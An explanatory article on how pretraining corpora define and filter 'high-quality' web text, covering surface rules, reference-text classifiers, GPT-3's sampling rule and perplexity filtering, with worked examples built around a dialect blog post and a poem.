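# How the quality of pretraining text is defined and measured

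## What quality means for training text, and where it is decided

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the pieces before it. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to make these predictions on a vast collection of text called the corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the web. Before training, developers discard most of the web text they collect and call the rest "high quality". They choose what to keep with quality filters, which range from simple rules about punctuation to ratings by other language models.

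Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and recent corpora contain trillions of them. The main source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month.

At each position in a text, a model spreads probability over all the tokens that could come next. Its loss is the average penalty it pays on the tokens that actually came:

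$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, and a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$, and is easier to picture. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely continuations. Low perplexity means the model predicts the text well, which can be true of both good plain prose and a legal notice that appears on a million websites.

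Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is not quite what users care about. Developers compare what models can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as school science, arithmetic or programming. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, built a suite of 43 such tasks to guide the development of its Olmo 3 models. The team also did not use four benchmarks until the release, so that it could not tune the models to them (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

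### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a retired bus driver in Barnsley writes a 700-word blog post, in broad Yorkshire dialect, against the council's plan to cut an evening route. He quotes the passenger counts, works out what the council would save, and answers the obvious objection. This hypothetical post will go through a real pipeline, for which Ettinger and colleagues published the number of documents that survived each stage.

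Most pipelines have a similar design. *FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new pipeline, calls the core design of existing ones "largely homogeneous". *CORTEX* (2026) compares four well-known corpora and finds that the pipelines for all four remove duplicates, and that all but the one for C4, the oldest corpus, extract the main text of each page.

**Extraction.** Common Crawl stores the page much as a browser receives it, so the argument about the bus sits among a menu, a cookie notice and a comment box. An extraction program strips the code and tries to keep only the article. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but the developers of a Turkish model, *MoganBert-TR* (2026), avoided it because it contains boilerplate and leftover menus. The choice of extractor affects the trained model. *FLUX* compares two earlier pipelines, Blu-WERP and DCLM, and finds Blu-WERP ahead directly after extraction,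 though much of the lead disappears once the surface rules have run.

**Surface rules.** The next rules check length, symbols and repetition, and take little enough computation to run on every document. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls between 2013 and 2024. A blocklist of web addresses removed about 1 per cent of them, length limits 40 per cent, symbol limits 22 per cent and limits on internal repetition 12.5 per cent. Some rules remove only certain lines, such as "items in cart", and keep the rest of the page. A blog post of ordinary length and punctuation should pass.

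**Language identification.** A small classifier estimates the probability that a document is in English, and the Olmo pipeline keeps documents that score at least 0.65. Many developers run this check first, but the Olmo team put it near the end because it is slow and the order doesn't affect the result. The check isn't meant to judge quality, but a page can fail it because dialect spelling can lower the estimate. Albalak and colleagues report thresholds of 0.5 for the corpus Dolma and 0.99 for C4, and they note that a lower threshold can offset some of these classifiers' bias against minority dialects, such as African-American English.

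**Removal of duplicates.** The pipeline then removes exact copies, near copies, and long passages that recur across pages. If Common Crawl visited the blog thirty times, the pipeline keeps one copy of the post. This step is mostly neutral, but Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier evidence that much-copied documents tend to be better, and removing the copies erases that weak signal.

**Quality score.** This is the first step that measures anything called "quality". A quality classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, scores every remaining page. The Olmo team trained theirs to distinguish explanatory answers and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text. A second classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics, so that the post is compared only with pages on the same topic. It would probably still score low, because it doesn't resemble an explanatory answer or a chatbot conversation.

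Albalak and colleagues describe all such methods in a common form. A utility function $v$ gives each document $x$ a score, and a selection mechanism uses the score to decide what to keep. The simplest mechanism keeps $x$ if $v(x) > t$, where $t$ is a threshold. Developers define quality by choosing $v$ and decide how much lower-quality text to accept by choosing $t$. Olmo 3 replaces the single threshold with a curve, so the score determines how often the model reads a document as well as whether it reads it at all. In the example plotted in the paper, the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of the text is removed and the top 5 per cent is included seven times.

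**Mixing.** Finally, developers combine the web text with other sources. Web pages make up 76 per cent of the tokens in the Olmo 3 corpus, academic PDFs nearly 14 per cent and program code about 7 per cent. Wikipedia, the standard example of good text, and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.04 per cent. To set the proportions, the team trained many small proxy models on different blends and chose the blend with the best predicted results on benchmark tasks. This sharply raised the share of web pages about science, mathematics and software.

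| Stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Surface rules and English filter | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality score, topic weights and sampling | 3.15 billion |

The quality classifier runs only after 96 per cent of the documents have been removed. Much of that loss is repetition, because the starting pool counts every visit to a page separately, but the surface rules alone removed about three quarters of the pool, far more documents than ever reached the classifier. Some developers openly describe such rules as judgements of quality. The Hindi pipeline in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) uses rules about well-formedness "to operationalize document quality". Three stages later, a language model rates the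 surviving pages for educational quality, so a page has to meet two different standards of quality.

### A word without a definition

Neither standard follows from an agreed definition of "quality". In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) note that the field often leaves the term ill-defined. Their two influential examples are the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and the one on CCNet, a pipeline that extracts text in many languages from Common Crawl. Both papers cite Wikipedia as an example of high-quality text without explaining what the phrase means. The abstract of *CCNet* (Wenzek, 2020) describes the target as documents close to "high quality corpora like Wikipedia", with no further definition.

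The meaning of "quality" can change within a single paragraph. *CCMatrix* (2019) uses the phrase "low quality content" twice in its short summary of the CCNet pipeline. The first use refers to navigation menus and cookie warnings, which the pipeline removes by deleting duplicate paragraphs. The second, a few lines later, refers to documents that have high perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. The phrase could therefore cover both a cookie warning, because it is duplicated across pages, and a post in Yorkshire dialect, because it is unlike the text in Wikipedia.

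Researchers disagree about which corpora have a quality filter. Albalak and colleagues list MassiveText, a DeepMind corpus, among those built without one, while Gururangan and colleagues cite the surface rules from the same project as an example of quality filtering. Both descriptions are correct because they use different definitions of the term. The broader definition, which includes surface rules, is more practical because a page that breaks a rule about symbols is excluded from the corpus just like a page with a low score.

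In a survey of the field, Albalak and colleagues write that "high-quality" is "not a well-defined term" for pretraining data. They use it to mean text that people wrote and probably edited, such as books, patents and journal articles, which excludes unedited text regardless of its content. Another survey, Wu's *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), also finds no consensus definition. Wu observes that nearly all earlier work uses quality to mean correctness or cleanness, while some studies also use diversity as a sign of quality and others treat it as a separate property.

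When developers do write down a definition of quality, it tends to be a list of properties. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) uses a language model to find faults in training text, and its instructions to the model describe good data as natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) uses eleven dimensions in four groups: language, knowledge, difficulty and information. Such lists show how many properties the word "quality" covers, but a list alone does not settle what to do with a page that has some of them and lacks others, such as one that is accurate but dull or natural but wrong.

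### Four senses of quality

Most of these usages come down to four ideas, which are worth keeping apart because different filters measure different ones.

**Clean text** has no stray code, menus, garbled characters or endless repetition. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) formalizes this idea by writing each item of data as $\xi_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is an ideal version and $\epsilon_i \geq 0$ is noise. Quality is highest when every $\epsilon_i$ is zero. The formula works well for text with a leftover menu, but it assumes that each item has a correct version. With dialect, somebody has to decide whether a word like "nowt" is noise.

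The GPT-3 and CCNet filters look for **text that resembles a trusted source**. The developer picks the reference text, usually Wikipedia, books or news, and never has to say what makes it good. Gururangan and colleagues argue that the choice still implies a language ideology, a shared and often unspoken belief about which ways of using language are better.

A reader may judge a text good because it is well argued, informative, true or simply well written. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, people labelled 2,520 documents as high or low quality, and a classifier was trained on the labels. The classifier works from statistics about characters, words and sentences, so it can reproduce people's judgements only to the extent that those statistics reflect them.

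Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, adopt the definition of high-quality text as **text that makes the trained model better**. An example is high-quality for a training run if using part of the training budget on it improves the result the developer is aiming for. Quality in this sense depends on more than the text, since the same page may help one model and add nothing to another that has already learned its contents. Xu and colleagues therefore treat surface rules and quality scores as fixed stand-ins for usefulness.

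The bus driver's post rates differently under each of these ideas of quality. It is clean after extraction, but it does not resemble Wikipedia or a newspaper. A reader from Barnsley would probably judge it good, while a reader from elsewhere might stop after two lines. Whether it would improve a model depends on the model's purpose. It is unlikely to raise a score on school science questions, but it could help a model that has to understand people who write as he does.

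A fluent false news story has nearly the opposite profile. It is clean and very closely resembles the trusted source, but a reader who checked the facts would reject it. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. They found no significant difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.085), and samples of that size would very likely have revealed a large one. The filter was detecting news style, which reliable and unreliable outlets share.

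The text that readers judge to be good may also differ from the text that is most useful for training. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compares two quality classifiers for French text. One was trained on the DCLM project's examples of good text, the other on ratings of how close a page comes to "textbook quality". The language model trained on the first classifier's selection did better on benchmarks, while the one trained on the second's only matched the baseline. The comparison covers one language early in training, which is too little to rank the two standards, but it shows that a developer cannot swap one for the other and expect the same model.

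## Rules about the surface of a page

A surface rule works in three steps. A program computes a statistic for the page, such as its number of words. It compares the value with a fixed cut-off. If the value falls on the wrong side, it discards the page, or sometimes only a line of it. In the notation used earlier for filters, a set of page-level rules amounts to

$$v(x) = \prod_{j} \mathbf{1}\left[a_j \leq s_j(x) \leq b_j\right]$$

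where $s_j(x)$ is the $j$-th statistic of page $x$, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are its lower and upper cut-offs. The product is 1 if the page passes every rule and 0 if it fails even one. Small errors therefore add up. If ten independent rules each wrongly rejected 2 per cent of good pages, the set would reject about 18 per cent of them.

### Where the rules came from

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4 from Common Crawl's extracted text for April 2019. Most of that text, they found, was not natural language but menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates. Their best-known rule works line by line. It keeps a line only if the line ends in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark, which menus and buttons rarely do. A line also needs at least three words, and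 a page at least five sentences. (Accounts of the page minimum differ: Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, put it at three.)

Other C4 rules search for particular strings. One deletes any line with the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch it on. Another drops any page with "lorem ipsum", the placeholder text web designers use. A third drops any page with a curly bracket, since these are common in code and rare in prose. This removes stray code, but also any programming tutorial that prints a curly bracket. A fourth drops any page containing a word from a banned list.

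The most widely copied rules come from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper on DeepMind's language model Gopher. The researchers used them to filter the web part of the MassiveText corpus. They decided against training a classifier on Wikipedia or similar text, because it might favour one demographic or erase some dialects, and chose simple rules applied to the page as a whole.

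| Statistic | Drop the page if the value is | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | under 50 or over 100,000 | fragments, huge dumps of text |
| Mean word length | under 3 or over 10 characters | strings of symbols, words run together |
| Hash signs per word, ellipses per word | over 0.1 for either | lists of tags, truncated snippets |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | over 90% | bare lists |
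| Lines that end with an ellipsis | over 30% | pages of teasers |
| Words with at least one letter | under 80% | number tables, garbled text |
| How many of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* appear | under 2 | "English" pages without coherent English |
| Duplicated lines, duplicated paragraphs | over 30% of the lines or paragraphs, or 20% of the characters | uninformative repetition |
| Most frequent phrase of 2, 3 or 4 words | over 20%, 18% or 16% of the characters | the same, in short phrases |
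| All repeated phrases of 5 to 10 words | over 15% of the characters for 5 words, falling to 10% for 10 | the same, in longer passages |

Rae and colleagues explain the common-word and repetition rules. For the other rules, they give only the general aim of removing machine-generated pages and keywords written for search engines, so the targets in those rows are the most likely ones. They also limited repetition because language models tend to repeat themselves when they generate text, and repetitive training text may be part of the cause.

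*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reused Gopher's rules and added rules for individual lines, because buttons and counters still got through the extraction program. The filter deletes a line if it is mostly capital letters, contains only numerals, has only one word, or is a counter such as "3 likes". It also cuts phrases such as "sign-in" and "Read more..." from lines of up to ten words. If the flagged lines contain more than 5 per cent of the page's words, the filter deletes the whole page. The team wrote these rules after reading samples of the data, and called the approach "neutral filtering".

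### Testing the rules by training models

Both teams checked that their rules helped. Rae and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 gigabytes of text from each stage of their pipeline. Models trained on text that had passed the quality rules had a much lower loss on text from other sources than models trained on raw pages. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues measured models' accuracy on six benchmark tasks. Filtering removed about half the text and raised accuracy from 52.7 to 54.3 per cent.

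The same rules helped less on other corpora. They added 0.5 points on C4 but subtracted 0.4 on a version of OSCAR, another web corpus, after removing 40 per cent of it. On The Pile, which mixes web pages with other sources, the team first had to loosen two rules that would have removed books and code. The share of text removed did not predict the gain. Because the team applied all the rules together in these experiments, the results can't show which rules caused the changes.

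*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. To test the rules separately, Penedo and colleagues applied them one at a time to text that had already passed Gopher's rules at the original cut-offs. For each version of the data, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens, using different random samples, and averaged the scores.

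FineWeb began with C4's rules because C4 still beat FineWeb's own data on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the right continuation of a passage. The end-of-line punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule, but it removed about 30 per cent of all tokens. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8 per cent and a rule on word lengths 4.3 per cent, each for a small gain. Together, all the C4 rules except the punctuation rule removed about 7 per cent and gave a larger gain than the punctuation rule alone. FineWeb therefore uses all of them except the punctuation rule, which removed too much text.

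To find a cheaper substitute, they needed a sample of good text and a sample of bad text. A failed experiment supplied both. When they removed duplicates across all the crawls at once, the pages that survived from a 2013 crawl turned out worse than the pages they had deleted, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They computed over fifty statistics on this version of the crawl and on a version with duplicates removed only within the crawl. Wherever the two distributions clearly differed, they set a cut-off in the range where the bad sample dominated. This gave sixteen candidate rules, and they trained models on each. They kept three, which drop a page if:

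- at most 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation (removes 10 per cent of tokens);
- at least 10 per cent of its characters are in duplicated lines, half of Gopher's limit (12 per cent of tokens);
- at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3 to 4 per cent of tokens).

Together the three removed about 22 per cent of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 per cent.

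This is better evidence than inspection alone, but all sixteen candidates scored within a narrow range, from 42.0 to 42.9 per cent. A strict limit on frequent phrases removed 57 per cent of tokens and scored 42.58 per cent, while a minimum average of seven words per line removed 2 per cent of tokens and scored 42.56 per cent.

One candidate that FineWeb rejected used the same 12 per cent cut-off for punctuation but spared pages with no punctuated lines at all. It scored 42.72 and removed 5.8 per cent of tokens, while the adopted version scored 42.85 and removed 10.1 per cent. The adopted version therefore removed pages without any end-of-line punctuation, over 4 per cent of the tokens, for a gain of 0.13 points. With two models per version, a gap that small may well be due to chance.

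### A poem and a recipe

Suppose the retired bus driver also posts a poem, written here for the purpose:

> the last bus left at nine  
> with nobody on the top deck  
> rain ran down the shelter  
> and the timetable came loose  
> a fox crossed by the chapel  
> and sat where we used to wait  
> my father drove this road  
> and knew each stop by name  
> now the street lamps burn  
> to light the fox home

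| Statistic | Value | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 56 | Gopher: 50 to 100,000 | pass |
| Mean word length | 212 letters ÷ 56 words = 3.8 | Gopher: 3 to 10 | pass |
| Words with a letter | 100% | Gopher: at least 80% | pass |
| Listed common words | 4 (*the, to, and, with*) | Gopher: at least 2 | pass |
| Duplicated lines | 0% | Gopher: at most 30% | pass |
| Words in flagged lines | 0% | RefinedWeb: at most 5% | pass |
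| Lines ending in punctuation | 0 of 10 | C4: every line | fail |
| Lines ending in punctuation | 0% | FineWeb: over 12% | fail |
| Lines under 30 characters | 100% | FineWeb: under 67% | fail |

The poem passes Gopher's rules and RefinedWeb's, but C4's punctuation rule deletes every line of it, and FineWeb's rules reject it twice. Joined into one paragraph with five capitals and five full stops, the same words in the same order pass all four sets of rules. If the driver had stopped after the eighth line, the poem would have 46 words and would also fail Gopher's minimum word count.

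A single line can decide whether a filter keeps a page. A recipe might have ten short lines of ingredients followed by five sentences of method, each on a longer line of its own. C4 keeps the method and deletes the ingredients. FineWeb keeps the whole recipe because 10 of its 15 lines are short, which is 66.7 per cent and just under the limit. An eleventh ingredient would raise the share to 68.8 per cent, and FineWeb would remove the whole recipe.

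### Form without content

These calculations need only counting, so they take little compute. Anyone with the page and the list of rules can also work out why the page failed, which a classifier's score doesn't show.

Rules can also catch junk that a classifier would keep. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests Iocaine, a program that feeds generated nonsense to AI companies' web crawlers. When run directly on this text, the DCLM pipeline's quality classifier scored 89.7 per cent of it above the threshold for keeping. In practice, none of the text would reach the classifier, because language identification removes 93.9 per cent and Gopher's rules remove the rest.

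No rule in this section checks whether a page is true, useful or worth reading, so the fluent false news story from the previous section would pass them all. *Blu-WERP* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the text left after such rules is well formed but shallow, and adds a classifier to deal with it. *FLUX* also treats noise and "semantically weak content" as separate problems, and uses rules only for noise.

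The cut-offs also fit some kinds of writing better than others. Their designers had ordinary English web prose in mind, but a page of formulas has many symbols and few words containing letters. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked samples of what each traditional rule removed, then dropped five rules, including those on bullet points and ellipses, and loosened three. They lowered the minimum length from 50 words to 25, and the minimum share of alphabetic content from 80 per cent to 26. Pages that a model labels as mathematics, science or code are exempt from these rules.

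The new rules keep 87.3 per cent of documents, while the traditional ones would have kept 32.6 per cent. This gap shows how much the size of a corpus depends on a few numbers that DeepMind chose for one model in 2021. Li and colleagues take it as proof that the old rules discard too much useful text, but it isn't enough to prove that. Some of the extra pages may be bad, and their own quality model later removes about a third of what the looser rules let through.

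*Nemotron-CC* (2024) applies rules only to text that its classifiers rate as low quality, because the usual rules removed 18.1 per cent of the tokens that a classifier of educational value had rated highly. This saves good pages with odd formatting, but it relies on the classifiers to recognise nonsense, and the Iocaine test shows that a classifier can fail to do so.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

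Most recent web corpora still use some version of these rules. Olmo 3 takes its rules from DCLM, which took them from RefinedWeb, which had taken most of them from Gopher. The public release of FineWeb now includes crawls from 2025. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) keeps Gopher's 50-word minimum and its limits on the most frequent two- and three-word phrases, but its limits on longer repeats are much looser. Repeated five-word phrases may fill 60 per cent of a page, compared with 15 per cent in Gopher. It also exempts pages that look like mathematics or code from some of its other rules.

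C4's line rules are also still used, usually in altered form. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a German model whose developers combine C4-style rules for lines with Gopher-style rules for documents, both adjusted to German. *FineWeb2* (2025) resets many of the cut-offs for each language. It is also becoming more common to treat subjects separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, credits domain-specific curation with preserving text on science, mathematics and code.

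Some developers have added new surface statistics. GneissWeb starts from FineWeb, so its pages have already passed the rules above, and Emami Gohari and colleagues then filter them by a readability formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{words} + \text{words of at most three letters}}{\text{sentences}}$$

A lower score means easier reading. The cut-off depends on the page's topic because scientific and medical pages tend to score higher. The formula needs full stops to count sentences. The bus driver's poem has 56 words, 26 of them short. It scores 82 if a program reads the unpunctuated version as one sentence, and 16.4 if it is written as a paragraph of five sentences.

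## Scoring text by its resemblance to reference text

A developer collects text that is assumed to be good, and a program scores each web page by how closely it resembles that text. Choosing the examples takes the place of defining quality, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance what a bad page looks like, as they would to write a surface rule.

### Votes on Reddit

One influential set of examples came from OpenAI's work on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted varied web text, but like earlier researchers, they found that many Common Crawl documents were unintelligible. One earlier team had dealt with this by keeping only the pages most similar to its target benchmark. Radford and colleagues did not want to assume in advance which tasks their model would perform, so they looked for a more general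 sign of quality.

WebText is a corpus of web pages selected using Reddit users' votes, because paying people to read a web crawl would have cost too much. Reddit users post links and vote on each other's posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma. The corpus started from all outbound links with at least three karma, 45 million in total. After text extraction, deduplication and some cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes of text. WebText excludes Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

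Radford and colleagues describe karma as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". OpenAI argued in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that this made WebText better than corpora such as Common Crawl. But the votes are indirect evidence about the text. A user can vote for a headline without opening the page, and a page that nobody posts on Reddit can't get any votes. The bus driver's blog post would have needed a reader who thought to share it on Reddit.

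GPT-2 beat the previous best results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. This doesn't show how much the votes contributed, because the model was also more than ten times the size of its predecessor.

### From votes to a classifier

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, but even an enlarged version of WebText, its collection of pages linked from Reddit, had only 19 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, describes how the team filtered Common Crawl for text similar to trusted corpora. They trained a classifier to tell the trusted text from ordinary web text, then applied it to pages that had no Reddit votes.

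Developers still build such classifiers in much the same way, starting with two sets of documents. For GPT-3, the positive examples were WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web, and the negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl. Each document's label depends only on which set it comes from, so an excellent essay in the Common Crawl sample counts as a negative example.

Next, a program turns each document into numbers, called features. There are three common ways to do this:

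- **Word counts.** GPT-3's classifier counted words. A hash function, which turns any word into a number, assigned each word to one of a fixed set of slots, so the program needed no dictionary. Word order is lost.
- **N-grams.** An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. Counting pairs as well as single words lets the classifier tell "not good" from "good". The program fastText learns a short list of numbers for each word and each pair, averages them over the document and classifies the average.
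- **Embeddings.** A pretrained language model reads the passage and produces a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. This captures more than counts do, but it takes far more computation.

The classifier then learns a weight for each feature. With logistic regression, the method used for GPT-3, the score of document $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k f_k(x))}}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the value of the $k$-th feature, $w_k$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the weights so that positive examples score close to 1 and negative examples close to 0.

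As an invented example, suppose $b = -2$, each "because" adds 0.8, each "means" adds 0.6, and each "cart" subtracts 1.5. A page with two uses of "because" and one of "means" has a sum of 0.2 and scores 0.55. If the site prints "cart" once in a corner of the page, the sum falls to −1.3 and the score to 0.21, although the argument on the page is the same.

The classifier learns whatever most easily separates the reference text from ordinary web text, and that may have little to do with quality. Its score reflects how much more typical a page's words are of the reference text than of the web at large. The choice of reference text also affects how well the classifier separates the two. For *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus that includes filtered web pages, the developers trained one fastText classifier with all the corpus's sources as reference text and another with only OpenWebText2, a public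 recreation of WebText. They chose the second because the first was less sensitive. The full set of sources is very diverse, so more of the ordinary web probably resembles some part of it.

### GPT-3's random cut-off

Instead of a fixed threshold, OpenAI chose a random rule, because the team wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that looked unlike the reference text. For each page, a program draws a random number $D$ and keeps the page if

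$$D > 1 - s(x)$$

The draw comes from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how quickly large values become rare, and OpenAI set it to 9. In the version that the team's software used, values start at 0 and the chance of exceeding $t$ is $(1+t)^{-\alpha}$. (The textbook version starts at 1, so the rule would have kept practically everything.) Substituting $t = 1 - s$ gives

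$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

| Score | Calculation | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2^{-9}$ | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | $1.5^{-9}$ | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | $1.1^{-9}$ | 42% |
| 1 | $1^{-9}$ | 100% |

A page's chance of being included rises steeply at high scores. A page that scores 0.9 is 16 times as likely to be included as one that scores 0.5, while a page that scores 0.5 is only 13 times as likely as one that scores 0.

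*AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat different websites, found that classifiers of this type give most Common Crawl pages low scores. How many of these pages enter the corpus depends heavily on $\alpha$. *The Pile* reports that its own classifier would keep 59 per cent of documents at $\alpha = 1$, 24 per cent at 3 and 6 per cent at 9. At $\alpha = 9$, a page that scores below 0.1 has at most a 0.31 per cent chance of being kept, so such pages can make up only about a twentieth of the kept pages. At $\alpha = 3$, even a page that scores zero has a one in eight chance, and zero-scoring pages could make up as much as half of the kept pages.

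OpenAI set this parameter to 9 to match the distribution of scores that its classifier gave to WebText. *The Pile* uses 3 because that value produced a corpus of the size needed.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-3 filter lowered the loss on a range of text from other sources, but gave no figures. It also released neither the classifier nor the data, so any outside study of the filter has to use a reconstruction. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), for example, tested the rule with a substitute classifier.

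The reference text also influenced GPT-3 through the mix of sources. Filtered Common Crawl made up 82 per cent of the available tokens but only 60 per cent of those used in training. Training covered less than half of the filtered web text but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the enlarged WebText 2.9 times.

### Perplexity under a Wikipedia model

CCNet, the pipeline Wenzek describes, measures resemblance without negative examples. It trains a small language model on Wikipedia and uses it to calculate the perplexity of each web page. Perplexity is low when the model predicts the page well, which means the page's wording is close to Wikipedia's.

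The model is a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it. It does this from counts of how often sequences occur in Wikipedia, and it reserves a small probability for sequences that never occur there. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_{i-4}, \dots, x_{i-1})\right]^{-1/N}$$

This is the same quantity as $e^L$, written as a product. Suppose that every word is one token and that the model gives these invented probabilities to the same thought in standard English and in Yorkshire dialect:

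| Standard | Probability | Dialect | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| there | 0.01 | there | 0.01 |
| was | 0.1 | wor | 0.000001 |
| nothing | 0.001 | nowt | 0.00001 |
| left | 0.01 | left | 0.001 |
| **Perplexity** | **100** | **Perplexity** | **10,000** |

The first four probabilities multiply to $10^{-8}$, so the perplexity is the fourth root of $10^{8}$, or 100. The dialect probabilities multiply to $10^{-16}$, which gives a perplexity of 10,000. The words "wor" and "nowt" account for nearly all the difference. They also make the next word harder to predict, because the model's training text has no examples of what follows "wor nowt".

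CCNet sorts the pages in each language by perplexity and cuts the list into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. The cut-offs differ by language, partly because the Wikipedias used to train the models differ in size. The English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one. The head always contains a third of a language's pages, however much of its web text is junk.

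Wenzek found perplexity a fairly good guide to quality. Journalism and other well-written text was in the low-perplexity head, while lists of keywords had high perplexity. Word vectors, which represent the meaning of words as numbers, solved 77.9 per cent of analogy puzzles when trained on the English head, compared with 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail. But the tail also contained valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. The CCNet team therefore removed nothing based on perplexity and left that decision to the corpus's users.

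Very low perplexity can also be a bad sign, as with a much-copied legal notice. A neural language model uses much more context than the previous four tokens, so it also gives low perplexity to text that repeats within a page. For example, a cookie notice might appear fifty times in a row. If the first copy has a perplexity of 100 and the model gives each token in the later copies a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole page is about 1.2, far below that of any good article. CCNet reduces this problem by deleting duplicate paragraphs before scoring. Other filters keep only pages near the median perplexity.

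### Counting tokens instead of predicting them

Running a neural model over a whole web crawl is slow. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced it with a table of token frequencies. By Bayes' rule, the log probability that a language model gives a token has two parts:

$$\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \log p(x_i) + \log \frac{p(x_{<i} \mid x_i)}{p(x_{<i})}$$

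$x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$. The first part depends on how common the token is overall, and the second on how well it fits the preceding text. Only the second needs a language model. Seo and colleagues estimate the first by dividing each token's count in the corpus by the total number of tokens.

They then compute two statistics for each document $d$: the mean of the log frequencies of its tokens, $\mu_d$, and the standard deviation of the frequencies themselves, $\sigma_d$. The filter finds the median of each statistic across the corpus and discards the documents furthest from these medians. The reasoning, which comes from linguistics, is that ordinary prose mixes grammatical words such as "the" with content words such as "timetable" in fairly stable proportions, while much junk text does not.

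In a simplified case, each grammatical word makes up 1 per cent of the corpus and each content word 0.01 per cent. With logarithms to base 10, three pages would compare as follows:

| Page | Mean log frequency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, half grammatical words and half content words | −3 | 0.005 |
| List of product names | −4 | 0 |
| "the the the the..." | −2 | 0 |

If most of the corpus is prose, the medians will be near −3 and 0.005, and both junk pages will stand out. The method catches the repeated "the", which a neural model would soon predict easily. However, neither statistic depends on word order, so shuffling the words of the bus driver's post would not change its result.

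Seo and colleagues tested the filter on about 6 billion tokens of Dolma, a corpus already filtered by rules and other basic methods. Each method selected half of the text, and the team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the selections. They averaged scores from 20 benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on unfiltered text scored 5.8, compared with 8.2 for perplexity filtering and 9.2 for token-frequency filtering. Perplexity filtering took 216 GPU hours, mostly to train the scoring model. The frequency method took 15 minutes and used no GPUs.

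The time saving is clear, but the gain in quality is less certain because all of these models still scored close to chance. On symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic, training on unfiltered text gave the best score, 13.2, compared with 11.1 for filtering by token frequency and 7.9 for filtering by perplexity. Seo and colleagues suggest that the filters had removed some of the small amount of mathematics and code in the corpus.

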